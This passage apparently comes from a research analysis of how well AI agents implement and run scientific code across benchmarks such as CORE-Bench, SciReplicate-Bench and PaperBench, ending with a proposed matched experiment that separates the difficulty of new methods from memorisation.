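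Of the 92 mismatches, 51 are differences like this one. In another 29, the code contains an important component that the paper never mentions, and in 12 the paper describes a step that is missing from the code. About a quarter concern the steps of an algorithm, another quarter concern a loss function, and the rest concern the model's architecture, training, data or evaluation. At least half are in the kinds of code where new methods usually appear, so mismatches could lower scores on new methods even if the model being tested is able to implement them.

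People who reproduce a paper probably examine its main method more closely than its data loader, so they would report more mismatches in the method even if both were equally unreliable. Excluding changeable settings also removes many mismatches in routine training code. We can't tell from the 92 cases whether new-method code has more mismatches per line than standard code.

It is also hard to say how common mismatches are. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 user reports from 1,890 repositories and ended up with only 42 mismatches. Most users never compare the code with the paper, so this is probably a large undercount. A closer check of 20 papers found 129 mismatches, more than six per paper. However, all 20 already had at least one known mismatch, so they may be unusually unreliable. The true average is probably between these two figures.

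Supplying the missing details in the SciReplicate-Bench experiment helped one model a great deal and two others very little. This is still the best evidence of how much such gaps lower scores. Models may also fail to detect that something is wrong. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave models both the paper and the code, the best model found only 46.7 percent of the real mismatches between them. Models had the most trouble with components that the paper leaves out. A model writing code from the paper alone is even less likely to detect such a gap, because it has no code to compare with the paper.

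Most of the leading models also found fewer mismatches in papers from 2025, which came out after most of the models' training data ended. This suggests that familiarity with a paper helps, although the task involves reading code, not writing it.

### Running code that already exists

In CORE-Bench, the repository already contains the new method, and the agent only has to get it running. Nadgir and colleagues corrected errors in the original tasks and removed shortcuts, such as answers the agent could copy from old output files. The corrected version, v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

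Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with one scaffold, and several versions of OpenAI's Codex solved 38. Scores were also high on another 19 tasks, mostly in engineering and physics, and two versions of Codex solved them all. Recent agents have largely mastered this kind of routine work, at least for papers whose code is known to run.

The work still involves some problem-solving. In one task, a PyTorch data loader crashed because the path to the working folder was longer than the 108 bytes the operating system allows for a certain kind of connection. Several agents diagnosed this and changed one setting so that the loader no longer needed the connection.

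The scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues examined 56 failures across ten combinations of model, settings and scaffold. In 18, the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity. In another 17, it ran out of time, mostly after repeated failed repairs. It gave up in seven and couldn't install the required software in six. The remaining eight involved misread figures, web searches, rounding or the format of the answer. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent accounts for 19 of the 56 failures, so these counts partly reflect the problems of that one combination.

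Agents succeeded in 95.2 percent of cases when they made targeted repairs to the authors' code, compared with 67.8 percent when they rewrote the program from scratch. The gap was almost the same among the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. Agents probably resort to rewriting when a task is going badly, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the gap suggests that rewriting code introduces errors that running the original avoids, whether or not the method is new.

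In SA-Bench, protocol claims scored lower than method claims. The strongest model there was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as Opus 4.6. Agents of this generation could run existing experiments almost perfectly but wrote few complete experiments of their own, so an agent's ability to run standard code is a poor predictor of how much of it the agent will write. CORE-Bench rules out a general inability to install and run research software as an explanation for recent models' low scores, but it doesn't test whether they can write standard code.

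### Older models

Most tests that isolate new-method code used models that were well out of date by December 2026. The table lists the strongest or most recent models in each test, with rough release dates.

| Test | Models | Release | Age in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAlgo-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 2024 | Over two years |
| PaperBench, original results | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | About two years |
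| SciReplicate-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Early 2025 | Nearly two years |
| AutoExperiment | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Early 2025 | Nearly two years |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | Nearly two years |
| LMR-Bench | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 months |
| ARBench | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Over a year and a half |
| RExBench | Claude 4.5 Opus | Late 2025 | About a year |
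| SA-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | Under a year |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | Under a year |
| Scientific machine learning study | GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | Under a year |
| PaperBench, code-only | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max | Mid-2026 | A few months |

The three masked-function tests, SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench and AutoExperiment, have results only from models released by April 2025. Models at that time also failed at a lot of standard work. Even GPT-5, released in August 2025, failed 6 of the 39 tasks in the corrected CORE-Bench, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex failed one with the same scaffold.

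Scores on the code-only version of PaperBench have more than doubled since o1, although the judge also changed. If models have improved as much on masked functions, the scores of about 40 percent are far below what current models would get.

A model's age can't explain a difference between new and standard code when the same model writes both, but it does make comparisons between different models on different tests misleading. For example, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 39 percent on new algorithms with Opus 4.6's perfect score on CORE-Bench would mix the effect of novelty with the effects of a year of progress and a very different task.

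### A matched experiment

A better experiment would remove new and standard functions, one at a time, from the same repositories and have the same models restore them. Two annotators could independently label each function as new or standard, using the paper and its references, and discard any on which they disagree. They would then pair each new function with a standard one of similar length, with similar numbers of branches and calls to helper functions, because a ten-line loss function can be harder to write than a ten-line file reader.

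The standard functions should include older algorithms reimplemented as baselines. In the FRE repository, for example, IQL's loss would be a good comparison for part of the reward encoder, since both contain unfamiliar-looking mathematics but only the encoder was new. If a model did well on data loaders but badly on both of these, the mathematics would be a more likely cause than the novelty.

Each function would need an equally complete description. Annotators could write down everything required to reproduce its output, including constants and unusual cases, and ask a programmer who hasn't seen the original to write the function from that description. If the programmer fails, the description or the test needs to be revised. Every function would get the same number of test cases, with enough tolerance to accept valid alternative implementations.

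The models should attempt each function under three conditions: with the full description, with only the paper, and with neither. The last condition matters because of the AutoExperiment result. If a model can restore a function from the surrounding code alone, restoring it is poor evidence that the model can implement a new idea.

To measure the effect of memory, half of the papers should date from before the model's *training cutoff*, the point at which its training data ends, and half from after it. Let S be the pass rate on standard functions and N the pass rate on new ones. The change in the gap is

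$$\Delta = (S_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{after}}) - (S_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose a model passes 80 percent of standard functions and 75 percent of new-method functions from the older papers, but 78 percent and 55 percent, respectively, from the recent papers. The gap grows from 5 to 23 points, so Δ is 18. Recent repositories may be harder in general, but that alone would lower both pass rates. A large Δ would suggest that the model is weaker at implementing new methods, and that it did better on the older ones because it had been exposed to them after publication.

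Different results would favour different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| New functions score lower with the paper alone, but not with the full description | Papers leave out more of what new functions need |
| New functions score lower even with the full description, in both periods | New-method code is harder for the model, beyond the effects of missing detail |
| The gap is much larger in papers from after the cutoff | Training data helps with older methods |
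| Both kinds score equally badly | The model struggles with research code in general |

The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between pass rates of 70 and 50 percent takes about 90 functions of each kind, and detecting one between 70 and 60 percent takes about 350. Estimating Δ as precisely as a single gap takes twice as many functions in each group, because both of the gaps it compares are uncertain.

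Preparing a function takes a little over four hours at the rate Xiang and colleagues reported for SciReplicate-Bench. Preparing 90 functions of each kind from each period, or 360 in total, would take roughly 1,500 hours. That is a lot of work but realistic for a research group, which could reuse most of the functions for several models released around the same time.

Researchers could also check whether a model is relying on memory by slightly changing a published method. Baumgärtner and Gurevych created artificial mismatches by using GPT-5 to edit real repositories, typically changing only a few lines. For the matched experiment, annotators could make the same kind of edit to both the description and the reference function. If the model returned the published version instead of the edited one, it would probably be relying on memory.
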